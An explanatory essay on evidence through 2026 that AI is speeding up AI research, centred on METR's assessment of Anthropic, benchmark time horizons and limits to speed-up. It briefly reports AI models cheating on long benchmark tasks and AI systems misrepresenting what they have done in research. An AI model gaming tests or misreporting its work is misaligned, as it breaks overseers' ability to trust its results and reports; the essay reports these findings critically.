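The delays mostly average out when improvements are small, but when they are large, much depends on the first few. With doublings, the wait for the first takes up almost a quarter of the total on average, so an unusually long first wait pushes back the whole schedule. As the date approaches, the uncertainty also remains the same fraction of the average time left, whether that average is a year or a month.

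Li and colleagues say several times that these dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The dates hold only if r is exactly 1.386, AI already does all the research, and computing power and data never run short. Uncertainty about r alone makes the range of dates far wider. As an example, Li and colleagues used a spread of values for r that matches one of the 90 per cent intervals, 0.73 to 2.09, and found a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, half of the dates fall within about 17 months, but 15 per cent are more than five years away and 7 per cent more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 put the date enormously far in the future.

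A company could delay the date by assigning some of its AI researchers to safety. In the model without randomness, moving half of them permanently makes the wait about 2.6 times as long, but capability still reaches infinity. To prevent that, the share working on safety must keep rising with capability, to about 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. Even then, capability would grow exponentially, and safety research might not keep up.

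Finally, Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could distinguish an explosion from ordinary exponential growth. They made the test as easy as possible by letting the observer see every improvement as it arrives and know in advance what both kinds of growth look like. If each improvement were 1 per cent, an observer who accepts a 5 per cent risk of error could decide after about six and a half months, with ten months left on average. If each improvement were a doubling, the decision would take about 17 months, with less than two months left.

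## What has been measured by the end of 2026

Li and colleagues' imaginary observer sees every improvement in AI as it happens, but real observers have to rely on company announcements, benchmark scores and occasional outside audits. Some of the best-known people in the industry have nevertheless said that the singularity has begun.

On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman, who quotes both, takes the event horizon to mean a point of no return, which AI crosses once a system can improve itself without help. Altman claimed much less in his essay, "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Musk gave no definition, so it is hard to say what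 would show that he was wrong.

Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, makes a claim that is easier to test. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he wanted companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In a second essay, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that the risks depend heavily on what AI developers choose to do. His appeal makes sense only if Altman's event horizon metaphor, at least as Klainerman reads it, is wrong, because nobody past an event horizon can choose to slow down.

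### Who writes the code

Companies most often publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged (approved and added to its software), up from the low single digits at the start of 2025. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines does not measure their quality.

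Suppose an engineer typed 100 lines a day in 2024 and still does, while Claude adds 700. Output is eight times as high and Claude's share is 87.5 per cent, yet Claude hasn't taken over any of the engineer's old work. Anthropic's engineers actually spend their time directing and reviewing Claude, but you couldn't tell that from these figures.

In September, Anthropic published a measure that covers research as well as coding. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). By August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development,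 up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic worked out these shares by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias towards generous ratings wouldn't easily explain such a large rise in six months, but a change in how employees write about Claude might account for some of it.

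In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to work on. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. That figure counts running time, so an agent that runs for a day without making progress adds as much to it as one that spends the day finding a serious bug. According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

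### Twenty days out of a hundred

Even if a company automates most of its research, the remaining human work limits how much faster it can go. Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 days of work, and AI makes 80 of those days instant. The other 20 still take 20 days, so the company finishes five times as fast. A better AI can't raise that figure unless it also does some of the remaining work. Reassigning staff doesn't help either, because each improvement still needs 20 days of human work, so the same team can complete at most five times as many.

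| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If all the work that Claude leads had become instant and nothing else had changed, Anthropic's research would be only 35 per cent faster. Automation can also add to the work that remains. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude produces so much code. If extra reviewing turned the 20 days in the example into 30, the speed-up would fall from 5 times to about 3.3 times.

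The same arithmetic also gives reason to worry, because these limits rise steeply once most of the work is automated. Automating another 10 per cent of the work does little at the start, but going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the greatest possible speed-up, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. Progress could therefore speed up modestly for years and then very quickly as the last human tasks are automated, unless a shortage of computing power or something else held it back.

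Anthropic's employees think AI already makes them work much faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model put the figure at around 12. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double what they had reported a few months earlier.

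These answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to judge risk, citing the survey's small sample and framing, and earlier research showing that people estimate such things badly. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but there is less reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

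Even a correct answer of 12 wouldn't mean the company was progressing 12 times as fast. If people worked 12 times as fast on 55 per cent of what progress requires, and no faster on the rest, the overall pace would roughly double.

### Tasks longer than the test

Many people look at METR's time horizons to see whether AI itself is improving faster. METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which that curve reaches 50 per cent.

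Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes METR's results for early 2026. The best public models had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. Their 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which they succeed four times out of five, was only about an hour and a half. The scores for long tasks were also too high. When METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate because the model had cheated.

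The wide range comes from a shortage of long tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest ones, the curve doesn't fall to 50 per cent anywhere in the data, and METR has to extrapolate to estimate where it would. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from other scores that Mythos would have a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the set takes 30. METR said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding a 40-hour task means paying skilled people to spend a week on it, and long projects are harder to mark as simply right or wrong.

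METR still had this problem in late November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The time horizons are therefore least informative about the systems that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous AI, contains a threshold for the pace of progress itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions:

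- Anthropic observes or expects its AI to improve twice as fast as it did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's contribution to research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less confident in a private version of the report, where it called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. In September, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, this time in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card included an estimate that AI had sped up research by a factor of at least 1.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

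METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

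METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

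METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8. That is close enough to Anthropic's threshold that small changes in method could put the company above or below it.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason to keep them private, but it means the public has to rely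 on METR's judgement.

METR was more critical of what Anthropic had said in August. In a separate review, it calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

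On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for later models, not on its observations of the current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner says, both statements can be true. But Anthropic's declaration is partly a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

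### A jump or a steeper slope

Ord thinks the benchmark scores show a smaller change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which would tend to produce a one-off jump. If one model scores well above the old trend and later models improve at the old rate, a single straight line fitted to all the scores will be too steep. After allowing for a jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

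The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump with no change in slope. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for such a jump, but the unreleased models make that hard to maintain.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the redacted evidence.

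Anthropic may also have been catching up. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR suggests this may be because its figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

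The dates also cast doubt on whether AI caused the acceleration. The steeper trend began around October 2025, but Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. Claude could have helped in smaller ways before then, and METR was told that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it thinks AI's share grew afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours, METR also thinks that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough couldn't explain why the faster pace lasted so long.

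Trends have steepened before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. On three measures, the scores of these models jumped and then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

I estimate the change at Anthropic at between 1.4 and 2, and I think AI probably caused much of it. Several sceptics have moved towards this view. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to weaken it, but was convinced. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, said he had been seriously wrong.

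### Work without an answer key

All of these estimates depend on tasks that a computer can mark. In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that results on such tasks badly exaggerate what AI can do in a real job, using data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal work. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasters had predicted from METR's chart. It also grew more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research accelerates out of control within a few years.

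Naam's evidence is valuable because it comes from work that people needed done. But people choose which tasks to give the models, and they may attempt harder ones as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. His data is also of little use for judging Anthropic, which he notes hasn't released comparable figures. The reports of OpenAI's progress on messy work and Anthropic's progress on tidy benchmarks could both be accurate.

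Research also involves more than completing assigned tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results. This suggests that AI can write and run experiments more easily than it can produce a finding that experts accept. Two cases are too few to show how often that happens, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

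Chan and colleagues describe a similarly uneven record. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes misrepresent what they have done, which is a serious problem in research because someone then has to check the rest of the work.

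### Faster once, or faster each time

An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep increasing, but a doubled pace could stay doubled. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree, but think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

The 100-day example shows why the feedback can be weak even when AI does most of the work. Once AI has cut 80 of those days to zero, an AI ten times as good at the same tasks saves no more time. The feedback becomes strong only if each new system also takes over some of the remaining 20 days of work, or finds better ideas to spend those days on.

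Klainerman thinks people have mistaken improvements in parts of the process for the whole process. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests the results. He compares these systems to the components of a living cell. Chemists can make the components separately but have not got them to keep one another going. The comparison is a good argument against Musk and Altman if they meant a machine that improves itself without people. It is a weaker argument against Amodei, because people could keep the cycle of improvement going themselves and each round could still be faster than the last.

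Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its curves haven't flattened so far, according to The Decoder. That is weak evidence, as it was for Kurzweil's curve, because a curve shows little sign of a ceiling until growth is close to it. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view changed several times during the assessment.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. 80,000 Hours imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. But a speed-up of 2 could be followed either by 4, 8 and 16 or by 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, without ever reaching 3. We can't yet tell from the estimates for Anthropic which pattern to expect. They rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and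 1.9 in METR's report. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models, and the confidence interval for METR's figure starts at 1.5.
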